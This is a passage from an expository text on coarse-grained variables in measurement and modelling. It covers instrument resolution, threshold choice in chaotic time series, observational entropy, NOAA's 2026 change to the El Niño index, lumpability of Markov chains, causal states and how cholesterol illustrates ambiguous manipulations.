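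Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". People began with their sense of hot and cold and used it to pick out instruments that roughly matched it. They then trusted those instruments over their own hands, since the same lukewarm water can feel hot to one hand and cold to the other. Later they used better theory to correct the instruments. Since 2019 the kelvin has been defined without mentioning any substance, by fixing the value of the Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to energy, but everyday calibration still uses melting and freezing points.

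### States that are too close to tell apart

Every instrument has limited resolution. Indistinguishability is not transitive, as in the wall thermometer example, so it can't define blocks. In Henri Poincaré's classic example from *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), a person holding weights can't distinguish 10 grams from 11, or 11 from 12, but easily distinguishes 10 from 12.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made the same point with 401 cups of coffee in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). The first cup contains one cube of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more, so the last contains five. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but someone who likes one cube and dislikes five prefers the first cup to the last.

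Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. In the simplest version, each object has a value u on some scale, and a person notices that x is greater than y only if

$$u(x) > u(y) + \delta,$$

where δ is the smallest noticeable difference. With δ = 1.5 grams, this gives Poincaré's pattern.

Comparing each object with third objects works better than grouping every pair that nobody can distinguish, which would put all 401 cups in one block. The 12-gram weight feels different from the 10-gram weight but not from the 11-gram one, so comparing both with the 12-gram weight shows a difference that comparing them directly misses. Resolution therefore depends on which comparisons the protocol includes, as well as on the hand or the instrument.

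Rounding to whole degrees restores strict blocks, but it separates close readings at the edges. It puts 20.49 and 20.51 in different blocks, yet 20.51 and 21.49 in the same one.

Noise is another problem. Suppose each reading has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and the log is in whole degrees. The table shows how often a room's temperature is logged as 21 °C.

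| True temperature | One reading | Average of 16 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0 °C | 0.6% | almost never |
| 20.4 °C | 31% | 2% |
| 20.5 °C | 50% | 50% |

With a noisy thermometer, a microstate of the room has a probability of being assigned to each block. If the microstate also includes everything inside the thermometer, it belongs to exactly one block again, but the blocks then group states of the room and thermometer together. Averaging 16 readings cuts the noise to a quarter, which makes the assignment more reliable except when the temperature is exactly on the boundary between two blocks. If the 16 readings take an hour, the protocol measures an hourly average, which is a different variable.

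### Thresholds in the wrong place

Misplacing the boundary between two categories can do more damage than mislabelling a few borderline cases. Experimenters who study chaotic systems often turn a recording into a string of two symbols, one for values above a threshold and the other for values below it. Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000) examined the effects of choosing that threshold arbitrarily in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*.

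Their simplest case is the tent map, a rule that moves a number x between 0 and 1:

$$x \to 2x \ \text{ if } x < \tfrac12, \qquad x \to 2(1-x) \ \text{ if } x \ge \tfrac12.$$

We write L when x is below the threshold and R otherwise. With the threshold at ½, every string of Ls and Rs can occur, and each new symbol halves the range of possible starting points. A long enough string therefore locates the starting point to any desired precision. Mathematicians call a grouping with this property a generating partition.

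If the threshold is moved to ¾, an R can never follow an R, because any x above ¾ goes to a number below ½. Only 144 of the 1,024 possible ten-symbol strings still occur. Worse, some starting points become impossible to separate. The numbers 0.3 and 0.7 both get an L and both go to 0.6 at the next step, so their strings are identical however long the recording. Half of all starting points, those between ¼ and ¾, share their string with another point in this way.

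Topological entropy measures how fast the number of possible strings grows with their length. Counting the strings for four thresholds gives these values:

| Threshold | Topological entropy (bits per step) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.811 |
| 0.625 | 0.836 |
| 0.75 | 0.694 |

The entropy rises between 0.6 and 0.625, even though the threshold is moving further from the right place. Bollt and colleagues found that, in general, as the threshold moves away from ½, the entropy changes like a "devil's staircase", with many flat stretches, but goes up as well as down. An experimenter who adjusted the threshold until the entropy stopped rising could therefore settle on a wrong one. They also plotted entropy against the threshold for the Hénon map, a standard two-dimensional chaotic system, and for recordings of an oscillating chemical reaction.

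For one-dimensional systems like the tent map, the threshold should go at the curve's turning point. Kennel and Buhl (2003), in *Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data*, report no satisfactory general theory for finding a generating partition in higher dimensions. According to the *Memorial for Dr. Erik Bollt* (2026), Bollt argued that straight lines can't even approximate the correct border.

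### Scoring what a protocol leaves unknown

Observational entropy puts a number on how much uncertainty remains for someone who can only use a given protocol. Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues (2021), in *A brief introduction to observational entropy*, derive it as follows. Let p_i be the probability that the system is in block i, and V_i the number of microstates in that block. As in Gibbs's smoothing, the observer gives each microstate in a block the same probability, p_i / V_i. The Shannon entropy of those probabilities is

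$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{V_i} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \sum_i p_i \ln V_i.$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the reading, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains after it.

When both left cells of the four-cell box are hot and both right cells are cold, the observational entropy for the total is ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats, which equals the 2.58 bits that Gibbs's smoothing gave. For the left and right counts it is ln 1 = 0, because only one microstate has counts of 2 and 0. The advantage of using the two counts is smaller when one cell on each side is hot, because four microstates then fit the counts and the entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats.

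S cannot rank protocols when all 16 microstates are equally likely. It then equals ln 16 for every protocol, including an instrument stuck on one value, because it describes the uncertainty *before* anyone looks at the reading. In that case, the better score is the second term alone, which is the missing information calculated earlier (1.97 bits for the total and 1 bit for the two counts). Šafránek and colleagues note that either term alone is more informative about the measurement than about the state of the system, and a builder choosing a protocol wants information about the measurement.

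Adding a measurement never raises observational entropy. The order of measurements doesn't matter in classical physics, but it can in quantum physics, where one measurement may destroy information that a later one would have found.

The formula can also smooth out jumps in entropy at the edges of blocks. Šafránek, Aguirre and Deutsch (2019), in *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version*, point out that Boltzmann's entropy, ln V, jumps whenever a system crosses from one block to another. If the observer is unsure of the exact state, probability moves across the border gradually, so observational entropy changes gradually too.

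Like the other entropies, though, this score ignores the target, so a low one is not always worth having.

### The official definition of El Niño

El Niño is the warm phase of a natural fluctuation in the tropical Pacific, and La Niña is the cool phase. Both affect rainfall and storms far away, and organisations use official declarations to decide whether to prepare for them. Until early 2026 the US weather agency NOAA identified past events with the Oceanic Niño Index, which it calculates in four steps:

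1. Average the sea surface temperature over the Niño 3.4 region, which runs from 5°N to 5°S and from 120°W to 170°W.
2. Subtract the normal temperature for that month, taken from a 30-year baseline.
3. Average the result over three months.
4. Record an El Niño if the index reaches 0.5 °C in at least five overlapping three-month seasons in a row (October–December, November–January and so on), or a La Niña if it reaches −0.5 °C.

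NOAA could have chosen different numbers. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology uses a threshold of 0.8 °C and a different set of temperature data, according to WMO's *Understanding ENSO Indices* (2026). The weak La Niña of 2016–17 was official in the United States but not in Australia. The choice of data also matters because two standard datasets can differ by as much as 0.5 °C, equal to NOAA's threshold, according to IRI's *ENSO Forecast* (2026).

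The baseline has caused the most trouble, because the ocean is warming. *A Relative Sea Surface Temperature Index for Classifying ENSO Events in a Changing Climate* (L'Heureux, Tippett and colleagues, 2024) reclassified the years since 1950 using different baselines. Using the cool years 1931–1960 as the baseline gave more and longer El Niños, while using 1991–2020 gave more and longer La Niñas. NOAA's Climate Prediction Center had tried to solve this by comparing each five-year period with the 30 years around it. But that requires data from about 15 years into the future, so recent events had to use an older baseline, and their values changed later.

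The winter of 2019–20 counted as neutral until January 2026, when a routine baseline update made it a weak El Niño, as the weather blog post *A Historical El Niño (2019-2020) Created by a Climatology Update* (2026) pointed out. The following month NOAA changed the index, and the winter no longer counted as one.

The new index, which took effect on 1 February 2026, is the Relative Oceanic Niño Index. It subtracts the average anomaly (departure from normal) of the whole tropical ocean between 20°N and 20°S. L'Heureux and colleagues give the formula as

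$$\text{relative index} = (\text{ONI} - \text{tropical mean})\times\frac{\sigma_{\text{ONI}}}{\sigma_{\text{ONI}-\text{tropical mean}}},$$

where ONI is the old index and σ is a standard deviation. The subtraction makes the index vary less, so the last factor stretches it back to its old range. This allowed NOAA to keep the 0.5 °C threshold, although 0.5 on the new index no longer means half a degree of actual warming or even half a degree of contrast with the rest of the tropics.

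The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-05* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. The new index depends less on the baseline and follows changes in tropical rainfall more closely. L'Heureux and colleagues explain the physics behind the second reason. The temperature high in the tropical atmosphere is nearly uniform and depends largely on the average temperature of the tropical ocean. Air rises and forms rain clouds where the sea is warm compared with the air far above it, and therefore compared with the rest of the tropics.

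The change reclassified eight winters, the last of which was still in progress at the time. The National Weather Service lists them in *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026). Then, in August 2026, NOAA moved the index to a newer version of its temperature data. The last column applies the five-season rule to the new values, which Null (2026) tabulates in *El Niño and La Niña Years and Intensities*.

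| Winter | Old index | Relative index, February 2026 | Relative index, newer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–59 | El Niño | Neutral | El Niño |
| 1971–72 | La Niña | Neutral | Neutral |
| 1974–75 | La Niña | Neutral | Neutral |
| 1992–93 | Neutral | El Niño | El Niño |
| 2014–15 | El Niño | Neutral | El Niño |
| 2019–20 | El Niño | Neutral | Neutral |
| 2024–25 | Neutral | La Niña | La Niña |
| 2025–26 | Neutral | La Niña | La Niña |

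Two El Niños returned to the record, each because a single value rose from 0.4 to 0.5. In the Climate Prediction Center's *Cold & Warm Episodes by Season*, which uses the older data, the values for March–May 1959 and January–March 2015 are both 0.4. Even with the newer data, both winters qualify only if exactly 0.5 counts. The January notice says that values in past events must be "greater than" 0.5, whereas the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), from November, says "greater than or equal to". Applied to the published figures, which have one decimal place, the first wording excludes both winters and the second includes them. This kind of problem doesn't affect strong events such as the El Niño now under way, which had an index of 2.0 for August–October 2026.

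Whether the new index is better depends on the target. L'Heureux and colleagues found that it explains more of the variation in rainfall over Australia and the United States in key seasons, but is slightly harder to forecast for the first half of the year because it removes the tropical average, which helped forecasters. Predicting whether a coral reef will overheat requires the water temperature, including the part that comes from global warming.

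NOAA has a separate protocol for declaring El Niño as it happens, since forecasters can't wait for five seasons of data. They need a monthly value of at least 0.5 °C, changes in the atmosphere that match the warming, and a forecast that the warmth will last. An event declared this way can therefore be missing from the historical list later.

### What a protocol must state

A written protocol should let a stranger get the same value from the same system, apart from noise. It needs to state:

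- the quantity and the system it belongs to (the air in the room, not the wall);
- the instrument, how it interacts with the system, and what has to be true for it to work, such as shade or a known emissivity;
- the place and volume that the reading covers, and how to combine several sensors;
- the time of the reading, the averaging period and the sensor's response time;
- the calibration standards, the date of the last calibration and the formula for corrections;
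- the size of the noise and the number of repeat readings;
- the rounding rule and every threshold, including what happens to a value exactly on the edge, and whether rounding comes before or after the comparison;
- how long a value must stay past a threshold to count;
- the baseline, if the variable is a departure from normal, and when it changes;
- what to do about missing or faulty readings;
- the version of the data and software, and whether a revision also applies to old records.

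## Testing whether the variables predict their own future

With a written protocol, a model builder can collect a series of readings and check whether each one is enough to predict the next. Suppose the air in two rooms is at 20 °C, but the walls are at 15 °C in one room and 25 °C in the other. The air will cool in the first room and warm in the second. A model whose only variable is air temperature has to make the same forecast for both rooms, so it will be wrong about at least one.

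Variables are closed if their present values predict their own future as well as the microstate would. Air temperature is not closed in these rooms, because its future also depends on the wall temperature. Leaving out the wall temperature harms predictions most in models that run many steps ahead, because each step starts from the previous prediction and repeats the omission.

### Equal chances from every state in a block

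Closure is related to the Markov property. A Markov process is one whose future depends on its present state and not also on its past:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, s_{t-1}, s_{t-2},\ldots)=\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t).$$

Shalizi and Moore give the example of a particle moving at constant velocity. Its position and velocity together form a Markov process, but its position alone does not, because it takes two positions to work out where the particle is going.

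Now suppose that the microstates form a Markov process, where p(x → y) is the probability that x moves to y in one step, and that a builder merges them into blocks. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, sets out the condition that makes this safe, known as strong lumpability. For any blocks A and B, all the microstates in A must have the same total probability of moving to B:

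$$\sum_{y\in B} p(x\to y)=\sum_{y\in B} p(x'\to y)\quad\text{for all } x, x' \text{ in } A.$$

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved that the blocks form a Markov process for every set of starting probabilities if and only if this condition holds. When it does, the present block gives the same forecast of future blocks as the microstate, so the variables are closed.

Suppose that at each step, one randomly chosen cell in the four-cell box switches between hot and cold. (This is the Ehrenfest urn model, which textbooks usually describe with balls moving between two urns.) If one cell is hot, the total falls to 0 with probability 1/4 and rises to 2 with probability 3/4, whichever cell it is. The probabilities for the other totals also don't depend on which cells are hot, so the total is closed. Chakraborty traces this to a symmetry, since renumbering the cells doesn't change the rule. *Inferring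 Cooperativity From Pooled Measurements* (2026) gives a matching result for continuous-time measurements that record only a sum.

In a box with a million cells, the microstate has a million bits of entropy and the total has about 11. Knowing the other bits wouldn't improve a forecast of the total.

The same grouping can fail if the cells change in a different way. Suppose that at each step, two neighbouring cells chosen at random swap their states, so that heat moves along the row. HCCC and CHCC both have a left count of 1, but the heat can cross to the right-hand side in one step only from CHCC, with probability 1/3. The left count is therefore not closed under the swapping rule, though it is under the switching rule. The total is closed under both, though swapping never changes it. As *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) points out, whether the readings from a system form a Markov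 process depends on which property the observer measures.

States in the same block can still behave very differently, because strong lumpability requires only that they have the same total probability of moving into each block. Chakraborty gives an example with four states in two blocks.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | Total to {1, 2} | Total to {3, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
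| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If an observer records only which block the system is in, the record behaves like a series of fair coin tosses and has the same statistics in reverse. A record of the microstates has different statistics in reverse, because the system can go directly from state 1 to state 2 but never directly back.

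Readings can also form a Markov process for some starting probabilities and not for others. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) explains that a grouping is weakly lumpable if at least one set of starting probabilities makes its readings a Markov process. Similarly, if the tent map is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1, a threshold at ½ produces Ls and Rs that behave like fair coin tosses, which are a Markov process. But an observer who knows that the starting point is below 0.01 also knows that the first six readings will all be L.

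The tent map's readings also show that a Markov process need not be closed. The microstates 0.1 and 0.4 both give the reading L, but the next reading is L for 0.1 and R for 0.4. The microstate therefore determines the next reading, even though L and R are equally likely given the present reading alone.

### An example with three states

Suppose a system has three microstates, a, b and c, with these probabilities of moving at each step:

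| From | To a | To b | To c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The instrument gives the same reading for a and b, so it shows either "c" or "not c". Strong lumpability fails because a moves to c with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.5.

Just after the system leaves c, it is equally likely to be in a or b, so the chance that it returns to c at the next step is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30.

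If it doesn't return, the instrument shows "not c" a second time. The system was in a and stayed there with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or was in b and stayed there with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance that it is in a is therefore 0.45/0.70, or about 0.643, and the chance of returning to c is now 0.643 × 0.1 + 0.357 × 0.5 ≈ 0.243. Repeating the calculation gives:

| "Not c" readings in a row | Chance that the system is in a | Chance of c at the next step |
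|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.643 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.764 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.102 |

The present reading is the same in every row, but the forecast changes with the number of earlier readings. A long stay away from c is evidence that the system is in a, which it rarely leaves. This dependence on history shows that the instrument has merged two states with different forecasts.

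A builder who ignored the history and fitted a Markov model would estimate the chance of moving from "not c" to c as 1/6, the long-run average. The model would give the correct average length for a stay away from c, six readings, but the wrong distribution of lengths. It would predict that 17% of stays last a single reading and 2.6% last more than 20, but the true figures are 30% and 6.1%. Someone using it to plan for stays of more than 20 readings would encounter them more than twice as often as expected.

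If a and b instead both move to c with probability 0.2, the chance of returning to c is 0.2 after one, three or fifty "not c" readings. The instrument still doesn't distinguish a from b, but the reading is closed, and knowing which of the two states the system is in wouldn't improve the forecast.

### Repairing variables that are not closed

The most direct fix is to measure another variable. This requires an instrument that distinguishes a from b in the three-state example and a thermometer on the wall in the two-room example.

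If nobody can measure the missing variable, past readings may replace it. *Coarse graining via adjoint functors* (Lynch, 2023) describes four coins and a light that is on when all four show the same side. At each step, someone turns over the first coin. If the light is on, it will go off, but if it is off, it may come on or stay off, so the present reading isn't enough to predict the next one. Turning the coin over twice restores the original state, so the light is always in the same state as two steps earlier. Two readings in a row therefore predict all the later ones.

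Adding past readings doesn't always improve predictions as well as this. In the three-state example, the uncertainty about the next reading is 0.557 bits for someone who knows only the present reading, 0.533 bits for someone who knows all the past ones and 0.478 bits for someone who knows the microstate. The complete history therefore recovers less than a third of the predictive information lost by knowing only the present reading instead of the microstate.

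The remaining option is to keep the original variables and add terms for memory and noise. The two rooms show where these terms come from. Let x be the air temperature and y the wall temperature, each moving towards the other:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=k_1(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=k_2(x-y).$$

An observer who can't measure y can solve the second equation for it,

$$y(t)=e^{-k_2t}\,y(0)+k_2\int_0^t e^{-k_2(t-s)}\,x(s)\,ds,$$

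and put the result into the first:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-k_1x(t)+k_1k_2\int_0^t e^{-k_2(t-s)}\,x(s)\,ds+k_1e^{-k_2t}\,y(0).$$

The equation no longer contains the wall temperature at later times. The integral appears because warm air heated the walls in the past and the walls are now releasing that heat, with recent air temperatures counting for more than old ones. The last term depends on the walls' initial temperature, and an observer who doesn't know that temperature has to treat the term as noise.

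In the 1960s, Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig developed a general equation for how a chosen variable changes over time. *Generalised Langevin Dynamics* (Widder and Schilling, 2026) outlines its three parts: a drift that depends on the variable's present value, a memory term that adds up the effects of its past values, and a fluctuating force from everything else. The equation rearranges the microscopic laws, so at this stage it is no easier to solve than they are. Modellers usually make it practical by approximating the fluctuating force as a random process.

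Widder and Schilling warn that physicists often use the method carelessly. Under some technical conditions, the derivation is rigorous for Mori's version, in which the equation is linear in the chosen variable. For Zwanzig's nonlinear version, nobody has shown that the equation for the ignored part of the system has a unique solution. Widder and Schilling also object to the name "memory term", because the term describes a coupling between the chosen variables and the rest, which need not involve memory. The term is zero for some ways of separating fast variables from slow ones.

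Some merged states need no repair because the system mixes quickly within them. *Stochastic thermodynamics under coarse-graining* (Esposito, 2018) shows that the equation for the probabilities of blocks is not closed in general, because the rates of moving between blocks depend on how the probability is spread inside each one. If the system moves around inside a block much faster than it leaves, that spread soon settles and the rates become nearly constant. In the three-state example, if a fast process shuffled a and b thoroughly between readings, the chance of returning to c would be 0.30 every time.

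### Shalizi and Moore's procedure

Shalizi and Moore turn these repairs into a procedure, in a paper that they began in 2000 and published in a journal in 2024. It has four steps:

1. Choose variables that the observer can measure and wants to predict, and record them over time.
2. Put two histories of readings in the same group if they give the same probabilities for all future readings. These groups are called causal states.
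3. Compare the grouping by causal states with the grouping by present readings.
4. Add variables, or merge values, until the two groupings match.

The rule in the second step is

$$h\sim h'\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \Pr(\text{future}\mid h)=\Pr(\text{future}\mid h').$$

Lynch's light has three causal states. The first contains all histories that end with the light on. The second contains those that end with the light having just gone off, which means it will come on again. The third contains those that end with two "off" readings in a row, after which the light never comes on. These states correspond, in order, to the 2 coin arrangements in which all four coins match, the 2 in which only the first coin is different, and the other 12. An observer could therefore complete the description by recording the light and whether the last three coins match.

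Causal states predict future readings as well as the full history does. They are the coarsest grouping of histories that can, because any other grouping that predicts equally well is finer (apart from histories with zero probability). Their entropy, which Shalizi and Moore call the statistical complexity, is the smallest number of bits an observer must keep about the past to make the best possible prediction. The causal states also form a Markov process, even if the original readings do not.

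If the comparison in the third step shows that the two groupings are the same, the observer already has a good set of variables. Shalizi and Moore's example is the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium. Knowing their earlier values would not improve a prediction based on the present ones.

If the causal states are finer than the readings, the current readings leave out information that helps predict the future. For example, two pieces of iron in the same magnetic field can respond differently to a change in the field because they were in different fields before, an effect known as hysteresis. The observer therefore needs more than the strength of the present field to predict the response. They can either keep a record of past fields or measure how strongly the iron is magnetised now, because the present field and the magnetisation together give the same predictions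 as the record.

Spin glasses, a harder case, are magnetic materials in which some neighbouring atoms tend to line up and others tend to point in opposite directions, so no arrangement satisfies them all. The material gets stuck in one compromise arrangement after another, for times ranging from tiny fractions of a second to geological ages. Shalizi and Moore argue that an observer can avoid keeping an endless record of this past by using the probability of each compromise as a variable, because the future depends on these present probabilities and not on how they came about. This preserves the principle but requires an enormous number of variables.

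If the causal states are coarser than the readings, the observer is recording distinctions that don't help predict the future. For example, an observer can merge the opposite directions of the liquid crystal's arrow. In other cases, a variable has a real physical meaning but adds no information beyond what the other variables provide.

A variable can also lose its predictive value because the readings are too far apart in time. Shalizi and Moore describe an observer who measures the pressure and internal energy of a litre of ideal gas once a year. Both quantities fluctuate slightly, but the molecules mix so thoroughly in a year that last year's fluctuation doesn't help predict this year's. All histories give the same forecast, so there is only one causal state. Measuring the same quantities far more often would have made the readings useful for prediction.

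Shalizi and Moore also allow for cases where neither grouping is finer than the other. The observer then has to add some distinctions and drop others.

The procedure guarantees the best predictions that the *readings* allow, which may be much worse than those the microstate allows. For the tent map with every starting point equally likely, L and R are equally likely to come next after any history, so there is only one causal state and no sign that a better instrument would help. In the three-state system, the chance of returning to c is different after every additional "not c" reading, so there are infinitely many causal states, although one more instrument would have reduced the description to three. In practice a builder could merge all the histories ending in ten or more "not c" readings, since the chance hardly changes after that.

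The name "causal state" can also be misleading. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) points out that causal states support claims about what would happen under an intervention only if the observer can see the whole system, or if interventions leave the estimated probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, they are only the best available predictors.

### How much of a variable's information is predictive

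Shalizi and Moore also compare levels of description by their predictive efficiency, the fraction of the information in the present state that bears on the future. For a Markov process, it is

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{C-h}{C},$$

where C is the entropy of the present state and h is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who knows the present one.

In their cubic centimetre of argon, the internal energy has 33.3 bits. Over a millisecond, h is 4.4 bits, so the other 28.9 are predictive, an efficiency of 0.87. Over a nanosecond, about half of the microstate's bits are predictive, an efficiency of 0.5.

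The efficiencies of 0.87 for the internal energy and 0.5 for the microstate use time steps that differ by a factor of a million. Shalizi and Moore acknowledge that this puts the internal energy at a disadvantage, because it has to predict much further ahead. With a nanosecond for both, the internal energy's efficiency would be almost 1, and with a millisecond for both, the microstate's would be almost 0. The internal energy would therefore still rank higher if the time steps were equal, but the values 0.87 and 0.5 depend on the chosen time steps as much as on argon.

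The box gives a comparison with equal time steps. If one random cell switches at each step, the microstate has 4 bits and an uncertainty of 2 bits about which cell will switch next, so its efficiency is 0.5. The total has 2.03 bits and an average uncertainty of 0.78 bits about its next value, so its efficiency is about 0.62.

Shalizi and Moore say that a coarser set of causal states "emerges" from a finer one when it has a higher efficiency. Some coarse descriptions are less efficient than the detailed ones they come from, so they don't emerge. A variable can also be efficient without being useful. If neighbouring cells swap their states, the total never changes and has a perfect efficiency of 1, but it doesn't help predict whether the heat is about to reach the seal on the left-hand wall.

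### Closure for whole histories

So far, closure has been about how well the *present* reading predicts. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, uses a condition called information closure, which compares whole pasts instead. Let X be the microstate and Z the reading. The reading is informationally closed if

$$I(\text{past of }X;\ \text{future of }Z)=I(\text{past of }Z;\ \text{future of }Z)$$

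for futures of every length, where I is mutual information. Someone who knows every past microstate then has no advantage in predicting the readings over someone who knows only the past readings.

Informational closure is easier to satisfy. Three consecutive displays reveal the full state of the rotating three-bit register, so its display is informationally closed even though the present value alone is a poor predictor. The three-state example fails this test too, because even the complete history of readings leaves more uncertainty about the next reading than the microstate does.

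Rosas proves that symmetries can produce information closure. If the microstates form a Markov process and some relabelling of them leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged, then merging the states that the relabelling turns into each other gives an informationally closed variable. For example, when neighbouring cells swap their states, reversing the row doesn't change the rule. Merging each arrangement with its mirror image, such as HCCC with CCCH, reduces the 16 microstates to 10 blocks. The variable that records the block is closed even in the stricter sense.

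Rosas also tested the idea on a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which many connected neurons settle into one of several stored patterns. The networks had 400 neurons arranged in a square and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Some variables ignored rotations, reflections or both, so one might record only which letter the network was recalling. These symmetry-based variables predicted their own values 250 steps later substantially better than random groupings of the same size did. Matching the size matters because a variable with fewer values is usually easier to predict, whether or not it is closed.

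### Deterministic laws for large systems

Physicists who study very large systems often ask for more than a Markov process. Goldstein and Lebowitz, in *On the (Boltzmann) Entropy of Nonequilibrium Systems*, look for the smallest useful set of variables and give two conditions it should meet. The variables should typically follow a deterministic law that needs no further input from the microstate, and the actual microstate should be typical of its block, so that it follows that law.

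One example is a capsule of purple ink dissolving in a glass of water. If an observer divides the glass into many small cubes and records the fraction of ink in each, a diffusion equation predicts how the colour will spread. The number of cubes makes little difference, as long as it is much smaller than the number of ink molecules.

Whether a variable meets the standard can depend on the size of the system. With four cells that switch at random, the total is closed but jumps unpredictably. Now suppose there are a million cells, all hot at the start. After a million steps, about 568,000 will be hot, give or take roughly 500, so the fraction of hot cells follows a nearly deterministic curve towards one half.

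The second condition rules out descriptions that are too coarse. Goldstein and Lebowitz discuss a case from E. T. Jaynes in which a gas starts with more kinetic energy than it would have at equilibrium with the same total energy. As the gas settles, some of this becomes potential energy between molecules, and the molecules slow down. If the only variable is the number of molecules at each position and velocity, the entropy appears to fall, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. The actual starting microstate was not typical of its block, because most microstates with that starting distribution have a different total energy. Adding total energy to the description removes the problem.

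If variables follow a deterministic law, that law implies the second law of thermodynamics. Suppose the deterministic law takes block M₁ to block M₂. Then practically every microstate in M₁ must end up in M₂. The motion of an isolated system preserves volume in the space of microstates, so M₂ must be at least as large as M₁. Boltzmann's entropy increases with a block's volume, so it can't decrease.

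This standard is stricter than strong lumpability because it requires a deterministic law instead of fixed probabilities, but looser because it allows rare microstates to break that law.

### Testing closure with limited data

In an experiment, the builder usually has only a recording of the readings. The simplest test is to collect all the times when the present reading was the same, split them by the earlier readings, and compare the readings that followed.

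In 1,000 steps, the three-state system visits c about 143 times. After about 43 of those visits, or 30%, it returns to c following a single "not c" reading. After two or more "not c" readings in a row, the chance that c comes next averages only 14%. The difference is nearly four standard errors, so the builder can be fairly confident that the reading isn't closed. With 100 steps, there would be only about 14 visits to c and the difference would be little more than one standard error, so the reading could easily look closed.

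Testing for longer memory takes much more data. A reading with two values has 1,024 possible histories of length ten, so in 1,000 steps many of them occur once or not at all. A table listing what followed each history would then seem to predict even a fair coin, because it would be scored on the same tosses used to build it. Builders can avoid this error by fitting the table on one part of the recording and scoring it on another. They can also simulate many recordings from a fitted Markov model and check whether history improves prediction more in the real recording than in the simulated ones.

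Shalizi and Moore report that, under mild statistical assumptions, algorithms can recover the correct causal states from enough data. But no finite recording can rule out a memory longer than the recording. For example, an afternoon of thermometer readings cannot rule out the effect of a wall that takes a week to warm up.

If the builder also has the microstates, perhaps from a simulation, they can test this more directly by counting how often the system moves from each microstate in a block to each of the other blocks. They can then check whether the proportions differ from one microstate to another by more than chance would explain. This can reveal problems that don't show up in the readings alone, as in the tent map.

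Exact closure is rare, so measuring how far a variable falls short is useful. One score is the extra uncertainty about the next reading that comes from knowing only the present reading instead of the microstate. For the three-state system, it is 0.557 − 0.478 ≈ 0.08 bits per step. *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation* (2018) reports that researchers have built a similar measure into methods for merging the states of a Markov process. Whether 0.08 bits is acceptable depends on the tolerance and horizon that the builder chose at the start.

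A variable can also pass a closure test perfectly and still be useless. A variable that always equals 7 passes every such test, because the system stays in its single block with probability 1. At the other extreme, a variable that gives each microstate its own block always passes if the microstates form a Markov process. Readings taken too far apart can come very close to passing because, as with a constant, past readings barely help predict the next one. If an observer checks the three-state system once every 50 steps, the chance of finding it in c is 1/7 whatever the last reading was.

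Shalizi and Moore's procedure rules out a constant variable by requiring the causal states to predict the variables that the observer started with. A builder who uses only a closure test has to check separately that the variables predict the target. The three-state system has only two closed groupings, one that keeps every state separate and one that merges all three. The merged grouping does not help predict when the system will next reach c.

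## Testing whether a variable can be treated as a cause

A variable can predict its target well and still be useless for changing it. The reading on a wall thermometer predicts how warm people in the room feel only because the air temperature affects both. If someone warms the thermometer with a hand, the reading rises but people in the room feel no warmer.

A variable can also fail, less obviously, by merging states that have different effects. The standard example is the total cholesterol measured by a blood test, which is carried mainly in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who notice that people with high totals get more heart disease and therefore recommend diets that lower the total. Unknown to them, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Different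 diets change the two in different proportions, so their trials give conflicting results. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when setting a variable does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that

$$\text{risk score} = 10 + 0.10\times\text{LDL} - 0.15\times\text{HDL},$$

and that blood contains no other cholesterol. A total of 200 made up of 150 LDL and 50 HDL gives a score of 17.5. A total of 200 made up of 120 LDL and 80 HDL gives a score of 10.

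Total cholesterol could still be a perfect predictor. If everyone's LDL were three times their HDL, the score would always be 10 + 0.0375 × total. A person with a total of 240 would score 19, and a person with a total of 200 would score 17.5. But treating the first person until their total is 200 need not give them a score of 17.5:

| How the total falls from 240 to 200 | LDL | HDL | Risk score |
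|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall in proportion | 150 | 50 | 17.5 |
| Only LDL falls | 140 | 60 | 15 |
| Only HDL falls | 180 | 20 | 25 |

Collecting more data from untreated people wouldn't reveal the problem, because they all have the same ratio of LDL to HDL.

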